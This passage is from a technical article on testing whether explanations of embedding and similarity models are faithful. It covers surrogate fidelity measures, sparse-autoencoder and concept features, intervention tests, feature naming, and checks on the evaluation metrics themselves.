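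The other common global surrogate is an open model used in place of a closed one. A company may rank documents with an embedding service that returns scores or vectors but doesn't provide access to the model's weights. Methods such as BiLRP need those weights, so an analyst might run BiLRP on an open encoder that produces similar scores and present the result as an explanation of the service.

### What the usual measures leave out

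Suppose an encoder scores five documents against a query, and two surrogates approximate those scores. One swaps the scores of the first and third documents, and the other halves every score.

| Document | Encoder | Swapping surrogate | Halving surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

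Four measures of fidelity give very different results:

| Measure | Swapping surrogate | Halving surrogate | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (R²) | 0.998 | 0.04 | The order of nearly equal scores |
| Rank correlation | 0.60 | 1.00 | The size of the scores |
| Same nearest document | no | yes | Everything below the top result |
| Agreement on which of two documents is closer to the query | 70% | 100% | How much closer it is |

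The swapping surrogate predicts the scores almost perfectly but gets the top result wrong. The halving surrogate reproduces every ranking, but it could not explain why a pair passed a threshold of 0.7. Testers usually extend the nearest-document comparison to the top k results and report the share that the surrogate and the embedding model have in common. Both surrogates get 100 percent for the top three, which misses the swapping surrogate's error, so k should match the number of results users see.

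The choice of pairs affects all four. Most documents in a large collection are irrelevant to a given query. Almost any reasonable surrogate will rank a relevant document above a random one, so agreement on documents with close scores is more informative.

A surrogate with good average fidelity can also be poor for some groups of inputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted simple global models to classifiers and found that the simple models' accuracy for some groups of people differed from the average by up to 13.5 percent. The equivalent for a text encoder would be to report fidelity separately by language, topic and length.

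### A perfect match from the wrong feature

None of these measures can detect one important kind of error. Suppose an encoder gives two texts a score of 1 if both contain "flights" and 0 otherwise, while the surrogate does the same with "airport". If every text in the test collection contains either both words or neither, the surrogate's scores will match the encoder's on every pair, even though the surrogate relies on a different word.

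| The two texts | Encoder (uses "flights") | Surrogate (uses "airport") |
|---|---|---|
| both contain both words | 1 | 1 |
| only one contains the words | 0 | 0 |
| neither contains the words | 0 | 0 |
| both contain "flights" but not "airport" | 1 | 0 |
| both contain "airport" but not "flights" | 0 | 1 |

Only the first three rows occur in the collection. The surrogate therefore has an R² of 1 and a perfect rank correlation there, and it always agrees with the encoder on nearest neighbours and on which text is closer. Testing ten million more pairs from the same collection wouldn't change these results. The surrogate fails on the first pair of pages about airport parking, which it scores as similar and the encoder does not.

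A surrogate that gives "flights" 30 percent of the credit and "airport" 70 percent also fits the same test pairs, as does one with any other split. When features always occur together, fidelity can show that the encoder uses at least one of them, but it can't show which.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of how a surrogate can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Because variables such as race are correlated with others, a variable can be important in the linear model without being important in COMPAS. Even a good approximation therefore couldn't settle the dispute over what COMPAS depended on.

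Features don't have to be perfectly correlated to cause trouble. A strong feature that both models share can hide a complete disagreement about the rest. Suppose the encoder represents a text as (3u, w) and the surrogate represents it as (3u, t), where u is the broad subject, w is whether the text quotes prices, and t is whether it is formal. Each is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the others. The two dot products are:

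encoder: 9uu′ + ww′

surrogate: 9uu′ + tt′

Across random pairs, the scores have a correlation of 81/82, or 0.99. Among texts on the same subject, the first term is always 9 and the correlation is zero. A search page usually shows documents on one subject, so this surrogate would do very well in a test on random pairs but would not explain the order of the results.

Research on comparing networks has found similar effects. A common technique, representational similarity analysis, computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two sets of similarities. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that one easy feature can dominate the result even when a network also represents another feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether sums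 were odd or even appeared less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

The technique can also miss what networks have in common. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs allow networks to do the same job with different similarity tables. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), an analysis of linear networks, concludes that comparing similarity tables reliably reflects shared function only when constraints force a unique table. This is less of a problem for a surrogate of similarity scores, because if its table differs from the encoder's, its scores are wrong. But an analyst can't use similarity tables to decide whether two encoders compute the same thing internally.

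### Agreement on scores and agreement on effects

A tester who can edit the texts can easily show that the "airport" surrogate differs from the encoder. Deleting "flights" from one text of a matching pair lowers the encoder's score from 1 to 0 but leaves the surrogate's at 1. This suggests measuring two kinds of fidelity. Output fidelity compares the two models' scores, and attribution fidelity compares how much those scores change when the tester removes part of the input. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes an earlier version of attribution fidelity, called internal fidelity, which compares the attributions that a method such as SHAP gives for the two models.

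Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured both for eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, released in 2024 and 2025. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The output was the log-odds of the two answers, which measures how strongly a model favours one over the other. They removed one sentence at a time, recorded the change, and calculated the squared correlation between every two models. In a second run they removed single words. These are the medians:

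| Questions included | Removed part | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| all | words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| correct answer is yes | sentences | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| correct answer is no | sentences | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| correct answer is yes, both models right | sentences | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| correct answer is no, both models right | sentences | 0.197 | 0.508 |

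Across all questions, agreement between the models was much higher on the answer than on which sentences it depended on, and there was almost none on single words. Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or higher.

The lower rows show, however, that much of the agreement on outputs was agreement about which questions should be answered yes. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappeared, and when both models were right, it reversed. Part of the reversal arises because keeping only correct answers leaves less variation in the outputs to correlate. Still, output fidelity isn't always an upper limit on attribution fidelity. The broad subject in the invented example has the same role as the correct answer here, so testers of embedding models should also report agreement within groups of similar documents.

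Comparing the models' attention weights could also be misleading. Their average weights agreed at 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost none (0.002) of the effects of removing sentences from another model's input. An analyst who chose an open model because its attention matched that of similar models would have had little evidence that it was a good stand-in.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked at when the best open model could explain GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the open model's answer, that model identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence by word overlap was right 63 percent of the time, and choosing at random would have been right 29 percent of the time. On the other questions, the open model was right 47 percent of the time. Its overall confidence in an answer didn't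 help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

These results come from language models that choose between fixed answers, so they don't measure how far apart the two kinds of fidelity are for embedding models. The same test is easy to apply to embedding models, though. The tester removes the same parts of a query for both the encoder and the surrogate, leaves the document unchanged, and compares the changes in the two similarity scores over many pairs. If the surrogate is supposed to show which parts of the two inputs match, the tester should compare joint deletion effects instead. The test works on any embedding service that returns scores for any text. An analyst who can measure every effect on the service directly doesn't need a surrogate to learn them, so the practical use is to measure a sample of pairs and rely on the open surrogate for the rest only if its results agree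 with the service's on that sample.

### What the last few percent can contain

A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still lose the model's advantage over a simpler one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, leaving 8 percent of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained. On the true costs, however, the surrogate's R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model.

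Accuracy on the true costs doesn't test faithfulness, because a faithful surrogate should copy the network's mistakes. Copying them may account for some of the surrogate's shortfall. If all three models had been fitted and scored on the same data, the surrogate could fall so far below the linear model only if most of the network's error were linear in the inputs. The study also used small regression networks, not encoders. But the result is a useful warning for similarity scores, because counting shared words often predicts an encoder's score fairly well. If word counts explain 90 percent of the variance in the scores and a surrogate that includes them explains 92 percent, the surrogate explains only a fifth of the variance that word counts leave unexplained. That fifth is more relevant than the 92 percent to a user who wants to know why the encoder matched a paraphrase.

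In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the models on California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and in the highest tenth, but 0.29 in the lowest tenth. A surrogate that is adequate for one kind of input can therefore fail on a neighbouring kind, and the tester can find out which kind only by testing.

### An order for the tests

A tester can begin with the cheapest checks and stop when the surrogate fails one that matters for its intended use:

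1. Compare scores on held-out pairs. The split should be by text, since a surrogate that has seen a document in one pair may have partly memorised it. Report R² and a ranking measure, overall and among closely related texts, next to the same figures for a simple baseline such as word overlap.
2. Repeat this on shifted pairs, such as longer documents, another subject or another language that the encoder will meet in use.
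3. Test pairs that separate correlated features. To find them, fit a second surrogate from different features until it is about as accurate as the first. Then look for the pairs on which the two disagree most, and see which one the encoder sides with. If the collection contains no such pairs, write some, for instance by adding "airport" to a text that doesn't mention flights.
4. Compare the effects of interventions. Remove or replace the same parts for both models and compare the changes in their scores, using more than one way of removing them.

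A surrogate that passes only the first two checks can still be useful for predicting scores, for example to estimate which documents a closed service will rank highly. It must also pass the other two before an analyst can use it to claim that the service ranked a page highly because of a particular word. The checks for local surrogates follow the same order, but use new masks instead of held-out pairs and a different p instead of the shift. A surrogate built from sparse features must pass these checks in addition to any test of whether its features are labeled accurately.

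## Testing explanations given as concepts or learned features

A feature-based explanation might be that a page matched a search query because both are about air travel and low prices. This is correct only if those features of the embeddings produced the score and "air travel" and "low prices" are the right names for them. Either condition can hold without the other, so they need separate tests.

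### Splitting an embedding into features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a collection of embeddings. It is a small network whose first half turns an embedding into a long list of feature amounts, nearly all of them zero, and whose second half rebuilds the embedding from that list. Every feature has a direction, a fixed vector that usually has length one. The embedding x is then a weighted sum plus whatever is left over:

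x = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + r

Here w₁ is the first feature's direction and a₁ is its amount in this text. The vector b is the same for every text, and r is the remainder that the features don't capture. Training makes the remainders as small as possible with a limited number of active features. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) did this for the search model SimLM, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates. Their autoencoders have 24,576 features, of which about 32 to 128 are active in a typical text.

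Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, start from a fixed list of named concepts instead. The list contains 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions, and CLIP's own text encoder supplies a direction for each. To explain an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise this quantity, with no weight below zero:

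‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights)

The columns of C are the concept directions. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, and Bhalla and colleagues set it so that an image gets 5 to 20 concepts. CLIP's image embeddings lie in a different region from its caption embeddings, so the researchers first subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and rescale the result to length one. The average has much the same role as b.

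Both lists contain far more directions than the embedding has coordinates. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such a list an overcomplete dictionary. A space with 768 coordinates can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so many of SimLM's 24,576 directions must overlap.

### What a list of shared features leaves out

The overlaps matter when we multiply two of these sums. Let the document's embedding y have feature amounts c₁, c₂, … and remainder r′, and write x̂ and ŷ for the two embeddings without their remainders. If b is zero and every direction has length one, the dot product is:

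x · y = Σ over i of a_i c_i + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i c_j (w_i · w_j) + (r · ŷ + x̂ · r′ + r · r′)

The first sum covers features that both texts have, and it is the only part that a list of shared features shows. The second sum covers pairs of different features, and it is zero only if their directions are at right angles or the terms happen to cancel. The bracket contains every term that involves a remainder.

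Take three directions in a space with two coordinates: "air travel" (1, 0), "low prices" (0.6, 0.8) and "city breaks" (0, 1). The query has 2 units of air travel, 1 of low prices and a remainder of (0, 0.2), so its embedding is (2.6, 1.0). The document has 1 unit of low prices, 1 of city breaks and a remainder of (0.4, −0.3), so its embedding is (1.0, 1.5). Their dot product is 4.1:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
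|---|---|
| low prices in both texts | 1.0 |
| air travel with low prices | 1.2 |
| low prices with city breaks | 0.8 |
| air travel with city breaks | 0 |
| remainders | 1.1 |

The only shared feature accounts for 1.0 of 4.1, or 24 percent of the score. A tester should calculate this share first, since a list that covers a quarter of the score can't explain the rest, however sensible its labels. It's best to report the other groups separately too, because if the products of different features came to +2 and the remainders to −2, they would cancel and the share would be 100 percent by coincidence.

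If b isn't zero, it adds b · b, which is the same for every pair and so can't affect a ranking. It also adds the product of b with each text's own features, which can favour one document over another regardless of the query.

Feature amounts in these methods are zero or positive, so a shared feature can only raise the score. Anything that lowers the score, as "Paris" and "Rome" did in the flights example, must come from parts the list omits, so a user will learn very little from the list about why a page scored badly.

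We can avoid some of this by fixing the query and giving each document feature the number c_j (w_j · x), which is its amount c_j times the dot product of its direction w_j with the whole query embedding x. In the example, low prices gets 2.36, city breaks gets 1.0 and the document's remainder gets 0.74, which add up to 4.1. These numbers can be negative, and city breaks now gets credit although it isn't in the query's list. As is usual for one-input explanations, the numbers don't show which part of the query each feature matched.

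### A small error can erase a ranking

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder first by its reconstruction error, the squared length of the remainders. A low error doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder preserves the rankings. Suppose a query has the embedding (10, 1) and two documents have (10, −1) and (10, 0.9). Their cosines with the query are 0.980 and 0.99995, so the second document ranks first. An autoencoder that keeps only the first coordinate loses less than 1 percent of each vector's squared length. But all three embeddings become (10, 0), so both cosines become 1 and the documents tie.

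Park and colleagues use a stricter measure that divides the error by the error of always predicting the average embedding. Here the result is 1.11, which is worse than predicting the average, so the measure would detect the problem. It would fail to do so if the collection also had texts on another subject, with embeddings such as (−10, 1), (−10, −1) and (−10, 0.9). The average would then lie near zero and the normalised error would fall to 0.009, although the ranking within each subject would still be lost.

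A large error can also be harmless, because the document's remainder changes its score by x · r′, which is zero if the remainder is at right angles to the query. So a tester has to rebuild the embeddings and compare the scores and rankings with the originals. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a similar comparison for language models, which involves feeding the rebuilt vector into the network's remaining layers. A dual encoder has no layers left, so the comparison takes only one dot product per pair.

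SpLiCE shows how much the choice of evaluation measure matters. Its rebuilt embeddings kept most of CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right class name for an image, but their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes "noise" unrelated to the meaning of an image. Even if they are right, a faithful explanation of two photographs' similarity score has to include any noise that affects it.

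They also tested whether CLIP's embeddings combine linearly, as a weighted sum requires. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that was closest to the embedding of the whole canvas. The best weights were close to one half each, which they take as preliminary evidence of linearity. But the cosine between this sum and the embedding of the whole canvas was only about 0.76, which leaves 42 percent of the squared length unexplained. For joined captions, the cosine was 0.88, which leaves 23 percent unexplained.

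### How much of the ranking survives in text search

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained autoencoders for two other search models, BGE and MiniCPM. They added a second training objective to keep the relative scores of a query's relevant documents close to the original ones. Both groups then searched the MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages three times, once with the original embeddings, once with the rebuilt ones, and once with the dot product of the feature amounts alone, which is the score that a list of shared features describes.

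The results below are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Encoder and active features | Original | Rebuilt | Shared features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM, 32 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.274 |
| SimLM, 128 | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.316 |
| BGE, 32 | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| BGE, 128 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| MiniCPM, 32 | 0.377 | 0.313 | 0.191 |
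| MiniCPM, 128 | 0.377 | 0.354 | 0.295 |

The loss from the original to the rebuilt embeddings comes from dropping the remainders, and the further loss with shared features comes from ignoring the overlaps between directions and the vector b. For MiniCPM with 32 features, the second loss is almost twice the first, so the products of different features matter. The SimLM figures somewhat overstate the effect of ignoring these terms, because Park and colleagues also capped the number of features per passage at 24 and 65 in that test.

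The second training objective helped a good deal. With reconstruction error as the only objective, BGE's shared features reached 0.276 instead of 0.331.

Reciprocal rank, like agreement with human ratings, doesn't measure agreement with the original model, although Kang and colleagues say that the retained accuracy affirms the features' faithfulness. Park and colleagues also compared the rankings themselves. On a standard set of queries, the rank correlation between SimLM's original and rebuilt results was 0.928 with 32 features and 0.959 with 128. The 32-feature version lost 20 percent of its reciprocal rank despite its high correlation, probably because changes among the first few results barely affect a correlation over a long list. On NFCorpus, a collection the autoencoder hadn't seen in training, the correlation for 32 features fell to 0.806.

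The features shown to the user may reflect the model's score even less closely. Park and colleagues multiply each feature's amount by a weight that falls to zero for features present in nearly every passage. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an amount of 4.94. The weighting reduced it to 0 and raised "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. The new list is more informative about the passage but explains SimLM's score less well, since SimLM doesn't apply these weights, and even a feature that every passage has can affect the ranking if its amount varies.

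They also asked six graduate students to predict which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher, using the passages and their weighted feature lists. In the most telling comparison, where SimLM had put an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left out a relevant one, the students were right 92.1 percent of the time. They couldn't have achieved this by picking the better answer to the query. However, no comparison group saw the passages without the lists, so we don't know how much the lists contributed.

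### Changing a feature in the embedding

Park and colleagues also use the lists to explain individual failures. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and missed the correct one about viruses. They attribute this to an immune-system feature that the wrong passage shares with the query. But the correct passage shares a different feature with the query, "Living as active state or ongoing condition", and that feature is stronger in the correct passage (4.72) than the immune-system feature is in the wrong one (2.93). The lists can't show which feature decided the result. A tester could find out by removing the immune-system feature from the wrong passage's embedding and checking whether the correct passage then ranks higher.

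The general procedure is short:

1. Use the explanation to predict how the score will change without feature j.
2. Subtract c_j w_j from the document's original embedding, leaving the remainder in place.
3. Recompute the score. For a cosine, this includes dividing by the new length.
4. Compare the actual change with the prediction, and with the changes from removing other features of similar strength.

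In the example with three directions, the list of shared features predicts that removing low prices from the document will lower the score by 1.0 and that removing city breaks will not change it. The score actually falls by 2.36 and 1.0, respectively. The explanation that held the query fixed predicts exactly these falls, so it passes the test and the shared list fails.

"Removing a feature" can also mean removing everything in the embedding along the feature's direction, including the parts contributed by other features and the remainder. The document has 1 unit of the low-prices feature, but its embedding extends 1.8 units in that direction. Subtracting 1 unit, which tests the feature's own amount, lowers the score from 4.1 to 1.74. Removing all 1.8 units, which tests the direction, lowers it to −0.15.

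Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, use the second kind. They argue that some aspects of a document affect its score without showing up as active features. To reveal these aspects, they train three small networks to predict, from the document's embedding, the embeddings of a summary, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. Their explanation lists the features that are active in both the query's embedding and at least one of the document's four embeddings (the original and the three predicted ones).

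The researchers tested Xetrieval with the encoder e5-large on seven search collections, using up to four of the 32 nearest documents for each query. For each query-document pair, they removed the directions of Xetrieval's listed features from the original document embedding and recomputed the cosine. For comparison, they also removed the same number of shared features found by an ordinary autoencoder and, separately, features that the document had but the query lacked. Removing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity on all seven collections, and by more on average than removing the ordinary autoencoder's features. Removing the features that the query lacked tended to raise the similarity.

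This is better evidence about the score than reconstruction error, because Cai and colleagues edited the original embedding and measured the score itself. But the comparison favours Xetrieval, which picks the strongest features from a larger pool, while the ordinary autoencoder has to use every feature the two texts share. The control is also easy to beat, because removing content unrelated to the query makes the document embedding point more towards the query, which raises the cosine. Features active in the query but absent from the explanation would make a harder control.

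Cai and colleagues also kept only the listed directions and discarded the rest of the document, which raised the similarity above its original value. They count this in favour of the explanation. The increase shows that the listed features match the query, but also that they don't reproduce the score, since the discarded part of the document had been lowering it. Their removal test takes out all the listed directions together, so it can't show whether each feature belongs on the list.

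Some interventions add to a feature instead of removing it. When Kang and colleagues increased the query's strongest feature in each relevant document, the reciprocal rank rose to the maximum of 1.0. This was almost inevitable, because adding δ units of a direction w_j to a document's embedding changes its dot product with the query embedding x by δ (w_j · x). A query's strongest feature normally points towards the query, so a large enough δ puts any document first. The result shows that the feature can steer the search, but not that the original score depended on it. Steering can also fail. For a question about the success of rehabilitation therapy, increasing a feature labelled "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" still left no related documents in the top five. Kang and colleagues describe the link between features and results as correlational and do not guarantee that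 an edit will have the intended effect.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether removing a concept affects only the tasks that depend on it. They set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in SpLiCE's descriptions of celebrity photographs. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for detecting glasses, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for detecting gender. The removal was therefore largely selective in SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings. To draw the same conclusion about CLIP, a tester would have to subtract the glasses direction from the original embedding, which still contains the large part that SpLiCE drops.

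All these edits happen after the encoder has finished, so they can show that a direction in the embedding raises the score, but not what in the text put it there. A feature called "low prices" might respond to the word "cheap", to currency symbols, or to the layout of an advertisement. To find out, the tester has to change the text, as in a deletion test, and record both the feature's amount and the score. If removing "cheap" lowers both, and adding back the lost amount of the feature restores most of the lost score, that is evidence that the word raises the score through the feature.

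### Concept explanations of image classifiers

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that removing concepts gives the network unfamiliar vectors, just as masking gives it unfamiliar images. This problem is serious in the middle of a network but less so for a finished embedding, because a dot product is calculated the same way for unusual vectors as for any others.

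Their alternative is to check whether the explanation can reproduce the model's outputs. They study classifiers, plus one model that estimates age, and only the final layer. A concept explanation there consists of directions and an importance for each. Their surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by its importance and adds up the results:

predicted score of class i = Σ over k of importance_ik × amount_ik

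The surrogate has no trained parts, since a user who reads the explanation would have to do its calculation in their head. One measure of its error is the average error over all class scores. Another is the error in the class probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and is at most 1. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, this second error is 0.3.

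To check the measure itself, they compared it with two earlier ones on explanations of known quality. The first explanation was the classifier's own final weights. The second had the same directions with random importances, and in the third everything was random. These are the probability errors:

| Measure | Own weights | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Ahuja | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
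| ICE | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The ICE measure does not detect the random importances because its surrogate never uses them. The ConceptSHAP measure scores the random explanation best. Its surrogate contains a trained network, which can apparently learn to recover the answer from random concepts. Kumar and Ahuja's measure gets the order right, but the perfect score in the first column was guaranteed because their surrogate has the same form as the classifier's final layer.

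They then tested seven methods on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

ICE picks the same class as the model almost every time but still gets most of the probabilities wrong, so agreement on the top result is weak evidence of faithfulness here too. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The autoencoder's lead also depends on the network. In the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the autoencoder's probability error rises to 0.567 on the VGG11 network, even though its class scores are closer to the model's than any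 other method's.

The conclusion is slightly unfair to methods whose importances are meant only as relative weights, because doubling every importance in a correct set would raise the error without changing how the concepts rank.

None of these results come from similarity models, but the calculation is easy to adapt to them. A classifier's final layer takes the dot product of the image embedding with a fixed vector for each class. In a dual encoder, the partner's embedding replaces that vector, and the correct importance for concept k is w_k · x. An explanation that instead uses the partner's own amount of the concept is wrong whenever concept directions overlap.

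### Testing the name separately

A feature that passes all the tests described so far could still have the wrong name, because the results don't depend on the name. In most of this work, a language model chooses the name by reading the texts in which the feature is strongest.

The intruder test checks whether the texts that activate a feature have anything in common. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked for the odd one out. The language model was right 85.9 percent of the time for the autoencoder with 32 active features, 76.4 percent for the one with 128, and 46 percent for SimLM's raw coordinates. Guessing would give 10 percent. Park and colleagues wrote the feature names using the version with 32 active features, which had the clearest features but reproduced SimLM's rankings least accurately.

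The test never uses the name, though. Cai and colleagues use one that does, in which a language model receives a feature's description and a set of texts, half of which activate the feature, and has to identify those that do. Xetrieval's descriptions generally scored higher than those of the ordinary autoencoder and of an untrained one included as a control. Names can do badly on such tests even when the features are useful. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares three autoencoders for a language model. All three had nearly the same reconstruction error and scored about 20 percent when a language model described their features and then made predictions from the descriptions. Yet the best single feature for a classification task had an accuracy of 81 percent in two of them and 67 percent in the third.

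Directions in SpLiCE don't need to be named, because each one comes from a word. A tester still has to check that images with a high weight for a word contain the thing it names. Bhalla and colleagues checked photographs of monarch butterflies, which SpLiCE often described with "lilac flowers", and found purple flowers in nearly half of the photographs.

A feature's name can mislead users about what the feature responds to. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, Kang and colleagues list a feature named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions" among the five strongest. The passage mentions settling issues "out of court", so the feature may respond to the word "court" in any sense. A user who reads "tennis" would think that the encoder had badly misunderstood the passage. To check whether the feature responds to the word, a tester could write texts about tennis that avoid "court"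 and texts about lawsuits that use it, and see which activate the feature.

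## Checking the measures and judging conflicting results

Integrated Jacobians did best in most one-sided deletion tests on CLIP but did badly at ranking sets of tokens from both inputs. Results like these could mean that a method does one job well and another badly, or that one of the tests doesn't work. To find out which, researchers have to test the measures themselves. They can check whether a measure ranks explanations consistently from one input to the next, whether two measures of the same property agree, and whether a measure scores an explanation known to be faithful higher than one known not to be.

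### Whether a measure gives stable rankings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took the first two checks from psychological testing. They studied heat maps that give every pixel a number, for one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Each of the 10,000 test photographs acted as a judge that ranked the maps from four methods and an edge detector. They measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's α:

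α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 if every photograph produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Tomsett and colleagues tried deleting pixels from most to least relevant, deleting them from least to most relevant, and correlating each pixel's relevance score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. The highest α was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum.

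Averages over a large collection can hide such instability. Suppose one method beats another by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the 95 percent interval for the average is 0.014 to 0.026, so the difference is clearly real. But if the differences follow a bell curve, the better method does better on only about 53 percent of the photographs.

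Even a perfect measure could have a low α if one method were more faithful for frogs and another for ships, because the correct ranking would change between photographs. A high α doesn't prove that a measure is good, since one that ranked methods alphabetically would have an α of 1.

The measures also disagreed. A faithful map should score high on both single-pixel correlation and deletion starting with the most relevant pixel, but across photographs the two scores had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. Deleting the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best.

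Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. Similarly, a list of common words made without the encoder would probably do well in a test that removes the least important words first, because many encoders nearly ignore "the" and "of". Tests should therefore include a control like this as well as random removal orders.

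They tested only one network, so they present their results as an illustration that measures can be unreliable. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset.

### Whether a measure prefers the faithful explanation

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, added the third check. They studied attributions that give each token a number, for two text classifiers. Their name for the property they measured is diagnosticity:

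diagnosticity = P(the measure prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Since nobody knows the correct explanation of a real classifier's output, they used an attribution method's output as u and random numbers as v. The methods were LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, and word omission, which removes one word at a time and records the effect. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each classifier on each of three datasets. These are averages over the datasets:

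| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, smaller network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words return in order | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

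Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and need few model runs. The measure in the last row is less misleading than its score suggests, because ties are common and count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations usually get zero. A face verification test that checks only whether masking the highest-ranked region reverses the decision would have the same problem.

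The study has three weaknesses for someone choosing a measure. First, it assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by less than ε if each pair has a chance of less than ε of being the wrong way round, but they don't measure ε. Second, some of the supposedly faithful explanations come from removing words, which favours measures that also remove words. Third, random numbers are easy to tell from a faithful explanation, whereas a tester usually has to choose between two plausible explanations.

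The results also depend on the setting. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), a version of comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of only 0.394. A soft variant, which removes more or less of each word depending on its attribution, reached 0.529. Which attribution method scored best still depended on the measure.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) provides a better source of unfaithful explanations. It studies explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences, either after an answer or as reasoning before it. Zaman and Srivastava edited a fact in two copies of a model so that both gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edited copy treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but "she is a researcher"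 is faithful only to the first copy. When applied to that copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "she is a lawyer".

The design depends on the edits having worked, so Zaman and Srivastava tested whether an edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that matched its edit. The measures' performance varied between tasks and models. The best measure overall replaces the written reasoning with filler symbols and records how the answer changes. Continuous measures generally did better than yes-or-no ones, though they could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

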